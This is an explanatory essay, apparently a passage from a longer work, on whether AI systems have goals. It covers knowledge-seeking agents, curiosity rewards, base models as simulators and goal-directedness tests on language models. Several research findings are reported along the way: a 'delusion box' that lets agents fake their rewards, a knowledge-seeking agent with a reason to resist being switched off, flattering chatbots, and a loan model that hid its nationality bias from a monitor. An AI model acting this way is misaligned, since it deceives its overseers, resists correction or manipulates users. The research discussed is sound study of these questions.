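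Training on outcomes as they occur would produce forecasts that stay true, but an honest forecast can still do harm, like the 90% forecast that causes the bank run it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a system only where there is a single self-fulfilling forecast and it is desirable. That would rule out both bank examples, and someone would have to know how the public reacts to forecasts before deciding whether to ask for one.

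Byrnes is most worried about a program that works out its own situation. If it has read enough about AI, it may conclude that people read its answers and act on them, even if nobody trained it on the consequences. He saw no practical way to prevent this. But a program that knew its answers had effects would not choose them for those effects unless it also made the reasoning mistake he describes or had acquired an objective of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues fear. A guarantee about the training method doesn't rule out such an objective.

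Even a predictor with no goals could become part of a system that has them. Butlin imagines a chatbot built on a model that is good at predicting how people will respond to what it writes. To make the chatbot act instrumentally, its developers would only need to add a way of rating possible future states of the conversation and a rule for choosing replies by those ratings. If they rated conversations by how much the customer spends, the chatbot would steer customers towards spending more, even though the model inside it still only made predictions.

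## Systems that act in order to learn

Developers could build a chatbot that rates conversations by how much it learns from them, rather than by how much the customer spends. "Its goal is to learn" would then be literally true, and would help predict what the chatbot does. Unlike the program with four bell curves, the chatbot should open a file of new data left in its folder, and it should ignore a file whose contents it has already learned.

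### Agents that seek knowledge

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, maximises rewards, so somebody has to decide what to reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that needs nobody to set its rewards, because its goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible.

The agent starts with a list of worlds it might be in and a probability for each. When it observes something, it discards the worlds where it would have observed something else. The less probable the observation was, the more it can discard, so less probable observations give it higher utility. In one version, the utility is the *surprise* of the observation, which is the negative logarithm of its probability.

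Suppose a robot has eight equally likely maps of a building. Behind door A, four maps show a corridor and four show a wall. Behind door B, seven show a corridor and one shows a wall. The average surprise is 1 bit for door A and 0.54 bits for door B, so the robot opens A, which lets it rule out four maps whatever it sees.

The robot can also plan. Suppose fetching a key gives the robot no information, but the key opens an office that looks different on every map. Fetching the key and opening the office yields 3 bits in two steps, while opening both doors yields at most 1.54. A robot that plans two steps ahead therefore fetches the key.

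The main result is that in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well, by its own utility, as the best possible policy (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). AIXI has no such guarantee for its rewards, because it may explore too little to correct its initial assumptions.

### Surprise is not information

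When chance is involved, an improbable observation can fail to rule anything out. Suppose an agent can toss one of two coins. It knows that coin A is fair, and that coin B is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides.

A toss of coin A gives 1 bit of surprise and no information about the coin. Coin B comes up heads with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$, so its average surprise is

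$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

To find the information, we compare the agent's uncertainty about coin B before and after the toss. It starts at 1 bit. Tails would prove that the coin is fair and leave no uncertainty. Heads would raise the probability of a two-headed coin to 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. The expected reduction, called the *information gain*, is

$$1 - (0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.92) = 0.31 \text{ bits}.$$

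The other 0.5 bits of surprise are noise. There is a 50% chance that coin B is fair, and a fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise even to someone who knows it is fair. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) makes the same general distinction: an agent may find an observation improbable because it is unsure which world it is in, or because that world is noisy.

An agent that seeks surprise tosses coin A, and one that seeks information tosses coin B. After 1,000 tosses, the first agent has collected 1,000 bits of surprise and learned nothing. The second can learn at most 1 bit from its coin. It has learned the full bit as soon as tails comes up, and after ten heads in a row, another toss is expected to provide only about 0.005 bits.

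In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent that seeks information. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An agent that seeks rewards may never learn to predict those consequences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such an agent can learn the value of what it does without learning the value of the alternatives, just as someone who always eats at the same restaurant learns how good it is but learns nothing about the one next door.

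Seeking surprise can go wrong even without noise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that we can picture as two buttons, either of which may end the experiment instead of showing a digit. The first shows a digit only 10% of the time, but that digit reveals which of two worlds the agent is in. The second shows a digit 50% of the time, and the digit is the same in both worlds. If the agent leaves the possible ending out when it adds up the surprise, the first button scores 0.43 and the second scores 0.5, so the agent presses the second, from which it can learn nothing. The problem disappears if the agent rescales the probabilities of the digits so that they add up to one.

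### Learning as a means

Many agents gather information because it is useful for something else. An agent that seeks rewards has a reason to toss coin B if someone offers to pay it for guessing correctly whether the coin is fair. An experimenter can find out whether learning is itself the goal by withdrawing the offer, because only an agent that seeks information will keep tossing the coin.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores whenever it could gain more information than a threshold, which falls over time, and otherwise pursues rewards. If we assume its goal is to learn, we can predict what it does while exploring but not what it does the rest of the time.

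### Can an agent fake its own learning?

A program that can change its own data can sometimes lower its loss without predicting better, so an agent might find a similar shortcut to knowledge. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines this possibility with an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that lets an agent replace its observations with the output of any program it chooses.

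An agent that seeks rewards would program the box to always show the highest reward. If the maximum reward is 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that seeks correct predictions would make the box produce a predictable sequence, which would blind the agent to the world.

An agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to keep using the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from a sequence it programmed itself. In MIRI's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau argued that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked by manipulating the environment.

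Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a theorem, and it depends on what the box can do. If the box could show the results of fair coin tosses, their agent, which seeks improbable observations, would probably keep using it, and only an agent that seeks information would leave it alone.

They also consider a world that can rewrite or delete the agent's code. The knowledge-seeking agent still explores there, but more timidly, presumably because a deleted agent learns nothing more. So a system whose only goal is to learn may still have a reason to resist being switched off.

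### Curiosity as a reward

No real program can do these calculations in full. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate the best policies for seeking knowledge, but their method gives no way to tell when the approximation has become good. Even a small world has too many possible layouts to list. Aslanides and colleagues count about 70 billion possible 6-by-6 grids in which each tile is either a wall or empty.

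Engineers therefore use substitutes that are easier to compute. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed *curiosity rewards*, which a program calculates from how well it predicts its observations. The reward can be the size of the program's prediction errors or the amount by which its predictions improve.

Suppose a robot explores a maze that contains a television showing random static. In a new room, its prediction error is 0.8 on the first visit and halves with each later visit. At the television, the error is always 0.25, because static can't be predicted. If the reward is the error, the room yields 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2. From the third visit the television yields more than the room, so the robot ends up watching static. If the reward is the drop in error from one visit to the next, the room yields 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, and the television yields nothing.

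In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues tested the version based on errors. They trained programs on dozens of games and simulations with no other reward, and many made progress in games whose score they never received. They then put a television in a maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel at random, which drastically slowed its learning.

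Rewarding improvement avoids the problem of the television, but the program has to estimate that improvement from errors that vary by chance, and it may abandon a subject in which progress comes late.

With either reward, "its goal is to learn" may describe the system during training but not the frozen policy, which may only have habits that were rewarded then, such as opening closed doors. Engineers could test this by putting the frozen policy in a building where the predictor already makes perfect predictions and checking whether the policy still opens every door.

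### Exploration without curiosity

A program can also explore well without being rewarded for exploring. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a program that receives no rewards, only a description of one state it should reach, such as a position in a maze. They investigated why it explores widely before it has ever reached that state.

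The program has two parts. The *critic* gives each state and action a list of numbers, called its representation. It learns to make an action's representation resemble those of the states that tend to follow it. The *actor* chooses actions whose representations resemble the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how well the critic has learned, that the actor is in effect maximising a reward equal to the similarity between the states it visits and the goal.

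At the start, every state has a high similarity to the goal. As the program visits a room without finding the goal, training lowers the similarity of that room's states. If the similarity is 0.9 everywhere and drops to 0.3 in the first room, the actor moves on to the next room. Once the program finds the goal, training raises the similarity of the states on the way to it, and the program keeps to that route.

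The researchers checked this by changing the representations directly. When they gave part of one room the goal's representation, the program was strongly attracted to that part and often made a detour through it on the way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the program avoided the room. This is better evidence than watching the program explore, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed too.

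Bastankhah and colleagues also found that the exploration didn't depend on neural networks. A version that stored each state's representation in a table explored the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in the same way. When they replaced the representations with a single similarity score for each pair of states, the program needed about 100 times as much experience, so the compact representations seem to make the exploration efficient.

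This program goes to unfamiliar places because they still look like the goal, and it would ignore a room full of things to learn if the room didn't. It explores even when the goal is imaginary. An observer who saw only its movements might well say that its goal was to learn about the maze. The experiments show that good exploration isn't enough to establish that a system acts in order to learn, but they used small mazes and puzzles, so they don't show what drives exploration in other systems.

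### The free energy principle and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a much broader theory, on which all living things act and learn so as to reduce one quantity, *free energy*. On this theory, an organism has a model of what causes its sensations. For a sensation $o$ with possible causes $s$,

$$F = -\ln p(o) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big].$$

The first term is the surprise of the sensation under the model. The second is never negative, and it measures how far the organism's beliefs $q$ are from the beliefs it should hold after the sensation.

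Suppose a rabbit's model puts the chance of a nearby fox at 10%, and the chance of hearing a rustle at 90% if there is a fox and 20% if there isn't. The overall chance of a rustle is then 27%, so when the rabbit hears one, the surprise is 1.31 nats. If the rabbit goes on believing that the chance of a fox is 10%, its free energy is 1.46 nats. If it raises that chance to one in three, as it should, its free energy falls to 1.31 nats. To reduce surprise itself, it has to improve its model or act, for example by moving somewhere quieter.

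The *dark-room objection* is that an animal with this aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen, but real animals play, explore and look for food. The objection would succeed against Ring and Orseau's agent that seeks correct predictions, which uses the delusion box much as the animal would use the dark room.

Friston and other defenders reply that surprise depends on the animal's model, and no animal has a model that predicts living in a dark room. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. An animal in the dark room is always hungry, so its surprise is 2.30 each time it checks. An animal that forages and is fed 80% of the time has an average surprise of 0.54, so minimizing surprise leads the animal to forage.

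Saying that the animal "expects to be fed" works, but the phrase now means what we would normally call "wants to be fed". The explanation is also open to the objection that the principle fits any behavior. If the animal had starved in the dark room, we could have given hunger a probability of 0.9 and said that the animal was reducing its surprise very well. The claim that an animal reduces its surprise is empty if we choose the model to match whatever the animal did.

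Friston accepts that nobody can refute the principle. He compares it to general principles of physics, such as the principle of stationary action, and says that people can test whether particular systems conform to it. This is reasonable, but the claim that an animal reduces its free energy has little content until somebody states the animal's model in advance. The prediction that a hungry animal will leave the room then comes mostly from the model.

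Defenders also have a reply that addresses exploration more directly. They say that an organism choosing between future actions minimises *expected free energy*, a quantity that is lower for actions that bring information. We can see the effect by adding coin C, which the agent knows has heads on both sides. Like the dark room, coin C never surprises the agent, so an agent that minimises surprise tosses it. An agent that minimises expected free energy, and doesn't mind whether it gets heads or tails, tosses coin B, as an agent that seeks information would.

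This answers the dark-room objection only because the extra term rewards information, so any version without that term still faces the problem. Even with the term, learning is only part of what the organism aims at, since it also has to bring about the states it should be in according to its model.

### Learning with no end

An agent that seeks information about coin B eventually runs out of things to learn. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to treating all learning this way, as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. They suggest also treating learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving for as long as it runs.

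The two views favour different programs. Suppose "lion" fills 70% of the gaps in 1,000 savanna sentences, then only 30% after cheetahs take over. One program estimates the share of lions from everything it has read. After 100 of the new sentences, its estimate is still about 66%. Another program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new answer, counting "lion" as 100% and "cheetah" as 0%. By then its estimate is about 30% on average. But its estimate keeps fluctuating, and is typically about 10 percentage points off even if the savanna stops changing.

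Abel and colleagues ask what the goal of learning is when there is no solution to find, and leave the question open. Something can be a goal even if nobody can complete it. A thermostat never finishes keeping a room at 20 degrees, and people try to stay healthy all their lives. Abel and colleagues quote a similar point from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, that an agent can always be trying to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum.

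An endless goal still needs a way to tell success from failure along the way. Suppose someone replaces coin B every morning with another that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. There is a new bit to learn each day, and we can check each evening how much of it the agent has learned. The agent that tosses the fair coin forever also never stops acting, but it scores zero on the same check every day.

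A system can also adapt forever without acting in order to learn. The program that moves its estimate by a tenth never stops adapting, but it takes whatever sentence comes next. It has no way to choose between a sentence from today's savanna and one it has already processed.

Abel and colleagues also warn against assuming that a reward can express every goal. A fixed reward for each room of a building can't express the goal of learning about the building, because a robot may learn 3 bits from a room on its first visit and nothing on its second. The reward has to depend on what the robot already knows, as curiosity rewards do.

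### The difference a fixed dataset makes

An agent that seeks information can learn in an ordinary way, by updating probabilities when data arrive. A program fitted to a fixed dataset could do the same, but the agent's actions also affect which data it receives.

| | Photograph sorter | Agent that seeks information |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the next observation? | Whoever collected the photographs | The agent's own last action, together with the world |
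| What does it do with pure noise? | Sorts it like anything else | Leaves it for something it can learn from |
| What if a source of data has nothing more to teach? | Goes through it again if asked | Goes elsewhere |
| What if learning requires a detour? | Cannot take one | Takes it if the information is worth the steps |
| What if one source becomes more informative? | Changes nothing about which data it uses | Switches to it once it finds out |
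| What would show that its goal isn't to learn? | It ignores a new file in its folder, as it always does | It keeps tossing a coin that it knows is fair |

To count as acting in order to learn, a sorter with a camera would also need to estimate how much each possible photograph would change its groups, and point the camera accordingly. If it took photographs at random, it might still learn a great deal, but it would photograph the same blank wall as readily as a new scene. To test whether it was choosing photographs in order to learn, we could cover part of the view with a sheet of static and see whether the camera turned away.

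## Applying the checks to a language model

During its first training, a language model has no more influence on its data than the photograph sorter has. Companies then usually train the model further, on conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. They may also run it inside a program that lets it search the web or edit files, which makes it more like the sorter with a camera. A claim about the model's goals can be false at one of these stages and true at another.

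### A base model and its characters

As with the lion-and-cheetah model, "its goal is to predict the next word" is true of the procedure that trains a base model, but not necessarily of the frozen model.

Base models continue text that is full of people who want things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example on its Alignment Science blog. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has secretly wanted the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic says writing this requires the model to represent what Linda, David and the story's implied author believe, intend and desire.

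"David wants the job" is an informative claim. If the story had said that David had just accepted a post elsewhere, he would have had no reason to spoil Linda's chances, and a good predictor should assign a higher probability to a warm reference. Anyone with access to the model can make this change to the story and check whether the probability rises. If it does, that would be evidence that the model represents David's goal, but not that the model shares the goal.

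In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus turned this point into a general view of base models, in which a base model is a simulator that can produce many characters with different goals but has none of those goals itself. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in 2023, describing what models do as role play.

To see what the view predicts, suppose we give a base model records of chess games, each stopped at a position where one move wins and a tempting alternative loses. Strong players find the winning move 90% of the time, and beginners find it 30% of the time. A model that predicts well will match both rates. The MEG score for the goal of winning is 0.37 in the strong players' games. In an equal mixture of both kinds of game, the model picks the winning move 60% of the time, and the score falls to 0.02. The goal therefore helps us predict what the model writes when it imitates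 a strong player. But assuming that the model itself wants to win predicts hardly anything across the mixture, because the model plays worse when the record names weaker players, which a system that wanted to win wouldn't do.

People often infer from the training objective that a language model is a pure simulator, but CoinRun is a reason to distrust that inference. A better test would be to look for something that stays the same whichever character the model imitates. Suppose one brand of tea appears in 2% of the tea-drinking scenes that people write and in 20% of those that the model writes, whether the character is a duchess or a burglar. The difference might be an ordinary prediction error, but a pure simulator shouldn't produce it, so it would need investigating.

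The word "goal" still adds nothing if someone proposes a goal broad enough to cover every character, such as "to be whoever the text calls for". This claim has some content, because it would be false of a model that made a duchess talk like a burglar. But it leads to the same predictions as saying that the model predicts text well.

The view is also less reassuring than it sounds. A reader who follows a simulated swindler's advice loses real money, whether or not the model has goals. And if a model almost always produces the same character, it becomes harder to say how simulating that character's goals differs from having them.

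### From many characters to one

Companies try to bring about that situation when they turn a base model into an assistant. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, OpenAI showed how in early 2022, in its paper on InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. Then 40 contractors ranked responses by how well they followed the guidelines for an assistant, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model's responses more like the ones the contractors preferred. With further changes, this model became the first version of ChatGPT.

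Training on chat sessions is still next-word prediction, only with different text. Reinforcement learning on whole answers comes closer to meeting Butlin's criterion for agency.

After this training, the claim that the model "tries to help the user" is worth testing. Given a page that contains only a question, a base model might continue with nine more questions, as if the page were an exam, while an assistant should answer the question. But the claim that the model "produces answers that people rate highly" predicts the same behavior here and in most other conversations, just as the coin and the end of the level coincided in CoinRun.

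Helping people and producing what they like to read call for different responses when the truth is unwelcome. Suppose a user shows the assistant a business plan in which an arithmetic mistake turns a loss into a profit. If the assistant's goal is to help, it should point out the mistake. If training has only made it produce what people like to read, it may praise the plan. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention the concern that current chatbots may amplify delusions in vulnerable users because they flatter and validate too much. Such behaviour counts against at least the unqualified claim that their goal is to help.

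The clearest way to find out what the further training contributed is to give a model the same choices before and after that training. If the simulator view is right, the base model's choices should depend on who seems to be speaking, so a pirate and a nurse would choose differently. The assistant's choices should stay much the same across a wide range of conversations, and that stability would justify attributing them to the model rather than to a character.

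### Do stated preferences affect anything else?

In a *paired-choice* experiment, researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, such as two policies or two numbers of lives saved. The answers are consistent enough that *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) refers to "emergent value systems" in its title. This consistency makes a claim about the model's preferences informative, as with Brown and Young's maze policies.

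But a model might give consistent answers without acting on them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, reports experiments that tested this by putting models in situations where they could vary the quality of their work. The quality changed when the prompt urged the models to make an effort, told them to play a role or suggested that the task was harmful. It didn't change when they had an opportunity to achieve an outcome they had said they preferred. The post concludes that paired choices are not evidence that models have values that motivate behaviour in the way human values do.

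The models probably weren't already working as well as they could, since other changes to the prompt affected the quality of their work. But they may not have treated the opportunity as real. A person might not work harder either if a stranger promised that a better essay would save a thousand lives. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a model a task where the result visibly depends on the quality of its work.

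The evidence is better for preferences about the work itself. In Anthropic's welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, quoted in May 2025 by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Claude tended to steer clear of tasks that might help someone do harm in the real world, and it favoured creative work, helping people and discussing philosophy. This pattern appeared in several kinds of experiment. Anthropic was assessing its own models, although Eleos AI, an organisation run by Butlin and his fellow philosopher Rob Long, carried out part of the assessment.

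The two findings are compatible. Models in the experiments with varying quality also responded to signs that a task was harmful. So "it avoids helping with harmful tasks" currently has more support than "it wants fewer people to die". The first claim is about how the model responds to requests, which is what its training scored.

### Planning within a text

A model that has a goal beyond its next word would probably have to plan for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, cites several studies in which language models selected later words before producing the ones in between. One of them is Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

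Suppose a model has to write a line that rhymes with "June". It might choose "moon" first and then write a line that ends with it. To check that the early choice affects the line, researchers could replace the model's internal representation of "moon" with one of "spoon" and see whether the words before the rhyme change to fit, perhaps by mentioning a kitchen. If they did, "it is writing towards that word" would be a good description, and we could use it to predict the words leading up to the rhyme.

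A goal of this kind lasts for one line. It also doesn't help distinguish an assistant from a base model, because predicting poems accurately requires working out where their lines are going. Planning makes it more plausible that a model could pursue a distant goal, but researchers would need other evidence to show that it has one.

### Why animals are easier

People understand an animal by relating what it believes, what it wants and what it does. If we know two of these, we can often work out the third. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a sausage, it probably hasn't noticed the sausage.

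We are often unsure both what a language model believes and what it wants. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a train leaves at 9:40, although the timetable in its prompt gives 9:10. It may have misread the timetable, or it may be imitating an unreliable guide. It might even want the user to miss the train. We could rule out some of these explanations if we knew what it believed, but we usually find out what an animal believes by assuming we know what it wants.

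Smith and colleagues think that reducing training loss, an obvious candidate for a model's basic drive, is too abstract to be a psychological goal. They compare it to genetic fitness. We can describe every animal as maximising the spread of its genes, but we don't expect animals to think about that. Evolution explains why dogs like meat, but to predict what a dog will do in a kitchen, we need to know that it likes meat.

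The usual tests are also harder to apply to a language model. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If the owner looks sceptical and the dog carries on as before, habit is the better explanation. A researcher can try something similar by changing a model's prompt. But models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, so the new prompt may change the model's beliefs or give it a new role instead of testing the goal it had.

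Animals do things besides communicate. If a man says the ice on a lake is safe but walks around the lake, his route is evidence about what he believes. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation can only produce another statement, and when two of its statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one to take as its belief.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of the model decided from the summary alone. The team had deliberately biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned more reward, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. "It aims to hide its bias from the monitor" fits this behaviour, but so does "it has a habit of describing some nationalities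 critically". Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

We could test this by telling the model that nobody was monitoring it any more. If it was hiding its bias, it should start to mention nationality openly, since that would be the easiest way to inform the second copy. If it had only a habit, its summaries shouldn't change. The test isn't conclusive, because the model might not believe us, but researchers can run it thousands of times with slightly different wording, which they couldn't do with a dog.

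### What philosophers say about a chatbot's desires

Dennett's intentional stance is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as rational given those beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman apply this view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that we have to take the intentional stance towards language models because their outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a person's, and knowing about their layers and graphics cards hardly helps anyone use them. That is a good reason to talk about goals, but it doesn't settle whose goals they are. We can predict a conversation by asking what a polite assistant would say next, just as we can predict the story by asking what David would do.

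In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine whether language models have internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but they are more cautious about the dispositions and treat whether the models have desires as an open question. The experiments on preferences also leave that question largely open, since a disposition to say "I prefer this" isn't robust if it doesn't affect what the model does.

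Some philosophers approach the question through meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that a model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, whose text gets its meaning from the people who wrote the original. They then raise the problem of new names. Suppose a chatbot finds a fault in a user's program and calls it "the Tuesday bug", a name nobody has used before. The name can't have inherited its reference from human writers. One explanation is that the chatbot intended the name to refer to that fault, and an interpretationist could accept this if it made good sense of the chatbot's behaviour.

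Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models can't plausibly have them, so their outputs have no literal meaning. Readers who are sure that "the Tuesday bug" means something will probably take this conclusion as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

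Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, offers a question that is easier to test. People converse for reasons. We ask a question, for example, because we want the answer and believe the other person may have it. Suppose a chatbot that is booking a flight asks, "Which date do you want?" If it asks because it needs the date, it shouldn't ask when the user has already given one. If it still asks, the question is probably just part of a routine. This test would show whether "it wants to know the date" helps to predict what the chatbot does, though not whether the chatbot has desires in the full sense.

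### A goal written in the instructions

When a model runs in a loop, a program carries out the actions the model writes, such as a search or a command, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next action. Its outputs now affect things besides text, so we can choose something other than the text as the target when we measure MEG. This matters because every deterministic model gets the top MEG score when the target is the text.

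In many of these systems, the goal is also easy to find because somebody has written it down. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the language agents Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent combined a language model with a stored description and a record of its observations. One description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents considered their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserved attention. *AI Wellbeing* argues that interpretationists have good reason to credit such an agent with desires. Philosophers who think of desires as dispositions would check whether the agent's overall behaviour is that of something acting on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

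The representation account gives us more reason to attribute a goal to this agent than to the base model or the chatbot, because we can identify the words that represent the wanted state and change them. If someone replaces the party with a bake sale and the agent starts asking about ovens instead of invitations, the words are affecting its behavior as a goal should.

The goal belongs to the whole system, since the same model could run ten agents with ten different goals. A system that is planning a party sends out the invitations even if, as a defender of the simulator view could say, the model is only predicting what somebody planning a party would do.

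### Willingness and ability

If an agent fails to reach its goal, it may not have tried, or it may not have been able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the resources and abilities one has to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with its own abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

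In one of the tasks, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, two chosen at random total 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest total 17.

Suppose one model measures well enough that its towers could average 16.8, but they average only 16.35. Its score is $1.35/1.8 = 0.75$. A second model measures badly, so its towers could average at most 16, and they do average 16. The second model scores 1, even though its towers are lower, because they are as high as its measurements allow.

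To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers that a builder with those errors would choose. They did the same for harder tasks, such as dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

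No model was fully goal-directed on the tower of two blocks, or on the task that combined all the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built its towers anyway. One reading was 11.32 centimetres, more than the height of any block.

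More measurements would have helped. If two blocks are really 9 and 8 centimetres high, measuring each one once puts them in the right order about 80% of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each does so 99% of the time.

The scores measured something different from success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it was part of a larger task, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling, except among the Gemini models. This consistency is the best evidence that the scores reflect a property of the models and not just of one task.

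The researchers also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than it could have.

A low score can have other causes. A model may lack the planning ability to see how the steps fit together, although the records showed that the models nearly always had the right idea. A company may also have trained its model to keep answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block nine times. Everitt and colleagues say they tested only the goal in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. So a low score shows that "its goal is to build the tallest tower" is an incomplete description, but some other goal may explain the rest of its behavior. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length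 because they often made up the environment's responses, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use now.

### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before it acts. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and received the whole grid as text. OpenAI trained it to reason and follow instructions, so the results are not evidence about systems trained by prediction alone.

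The model's moves fitted the goal well on easy grids and less well on hard ones. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and goal squares, made no significant difference, which rules out some simpler descriptions, such as "it tends to go right".

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In a third grid, which had two equally good paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time there, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

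"Its goal is to reach the square" therefore predicts most of what the model does, but not all. "It wants keys" would be a bad replacement, since the model left the key behind in 83% of the runs without a door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions don't completely suppress this association. Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in their game with keys and chests.

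### Reading the grid from inside the model

The same researchers used *probes*, small programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in about 70% of the squares, and it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. A simpler probe reached 39.1% accuracy on grids where the better one reached 75.7%. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy in reading the grid fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in reading the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.49%. Guessing would identify the move 25% of the time.

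There were also traces of longer plans. Before the reasoning, a probe could read the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes fit its own picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the grid that the probe had read. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the agreement may be luck, since often two of the four possible moves are good. Across all moves, 86.9% were right in the real grid and 82.5% in the one the probe had read, so the real grid explained the model's moves better. The comparison reversed when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, though this also gives each move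 more chances to count as right.

The most important gap concerns cause and effect. The researchers could change the model's moves only by altering its internal activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer didn't change the moves. Bastankhah and colleagues had more success when they altered the representations in their maze program.

Even a perfect picture of the grid would show where the model represents the goal square, but not whether it is trying to reach it, because a model told to avoid the square would need the same picture. To find something more like a goal, researchers could give the model the same grid twice, once with instructions to reach the square and once with instructions to avoid it, and look for an internal difference that reverses its moves when they swap it.

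### Choosing what to find out

Unlike the photograph sorter, a system with tools can choose its next observation, and in-context learning lets it use what it finds. "It acts in order to learn" could therefore be true of such a system.

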